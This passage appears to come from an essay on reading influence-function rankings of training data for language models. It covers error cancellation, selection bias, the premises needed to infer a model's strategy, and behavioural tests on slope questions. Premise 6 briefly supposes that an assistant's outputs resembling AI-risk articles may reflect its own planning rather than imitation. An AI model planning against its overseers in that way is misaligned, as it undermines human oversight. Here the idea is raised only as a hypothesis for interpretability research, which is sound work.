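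The results that hold up best are comparisons in which most of the errors cancel. Write the estimated score of a sequence as $\hat s(z) = s(z) + b(z)$, where $s(z)$ is the true influence and $b(z)$ is the error due to the approximations. For two sequences $z$ and $z'$,

$$\hat s(z)-\hat s(z') = \big[s(z)-s(z')\big] + \big[b(z)-b(z')\big]$$

If two sequences contain the same words in a different order, and the researcher scores both with the same model and settings, the errors in their scores are probably similar and mostly cancel when the scores are compared. This makes the constructed sentences about Zorald Pfaff strong evidence. Comparing two model sizes with the same procedure also removes some errors, but not those that change with model size.

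The score of the document ranked most influential is probably too high, because picking the highest of ten million estimated scores favours sequences with large positive errors. Conclusions drawn from a text's absence from the top results are also fragile. The text may have had little influence, but it may also have been outside the sample, acted through weights that the researcher did not score, or contributed to something the model has since learned so well that another copy would have little effect.

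### Why a stable ranking does not prove a strategy

Suppose the same kind of text stays at the top under every reasonable choice of curvature, layers and candidate pool. To conclude that the model uses a particular strategy, such as imitation or applying a procedure, we would still need several premises:

1. **The scores reflect real effects of training.** Agreement between several approximations supports this, but retraining is a better test, because the approximations could share an error.

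2. **The top of the list represents the influences that matter.** In the 2023 study, even the top 1% of sequences accounted for only part of the positive influence. An ability built from many small contributions could be missing from every top-500 list, however stable the list is.

3. **The effect of one more copy shows what the text contributed originally.** As with well-known sums, a text can be essential early in training and have almost no effect once the model has learned its content.

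4. **We have correctly identified what the model learned from the text.** The JavaScript function contains a formula for the slope, but also the word "slope", a typical order of steps and the layout of code. A reader naturally notices the formula. To find out which feature mattered, a researcher has to change one at a time and score the text again, as Grosse and colleagues did with word order.

5. **The model uses what it learned from that text when it answers.** Training data and computation are different things. From the same worked examples, one model might learn a method for subtraction and another might memorise a table of differences. Their rankings could look alike.

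6. **Other strategies would have produced a different ranking.** A list of articles about AI risk is what we would expect if the assistant was imitating them, but it is also plausible if the assistant was planning and used their vocabulary. Such a list barely favours one explanation over the other.

Varying curvature, layers and candidate pools helps with the first two premises. It does almost nothing for the others.

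A ranking can still be useful evidence. Suppose we initially think retrieval and a procedure are equally likely explanations for the slope answers. If the model used a procedure, there is a 90% chance of finding no answer documents near the top of the ranking. If it used retrieval, there is a 30% chance, because the sample might have missed them. Finding none then makes a procedure three times as likely as retrieval. If the chance under retrieval were 80% instead, the same finding would hardly change our view. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the study could have detected retrieval, which is why searching the sample for the answers was important.

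Testing the model's behaviour can rule out some strategies more directly. Ruis and colleagues chose types of question on which the models answered at least 80 of 100 examples correctly. With coordinates from 1 to 99, there are millions of possible slope questions with whole-number answers, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised most of the complete answers. But each question uses only two subtractions, and numbers in that range allow just 9,801 of them. A model could have memorised many of those and learned a general method for combining them. We would learn more about its strategy by testing it on much longer numbers, or by changing its internal calculation of a difference and checking whether the answer changes to match, than by ranking the same documents again.
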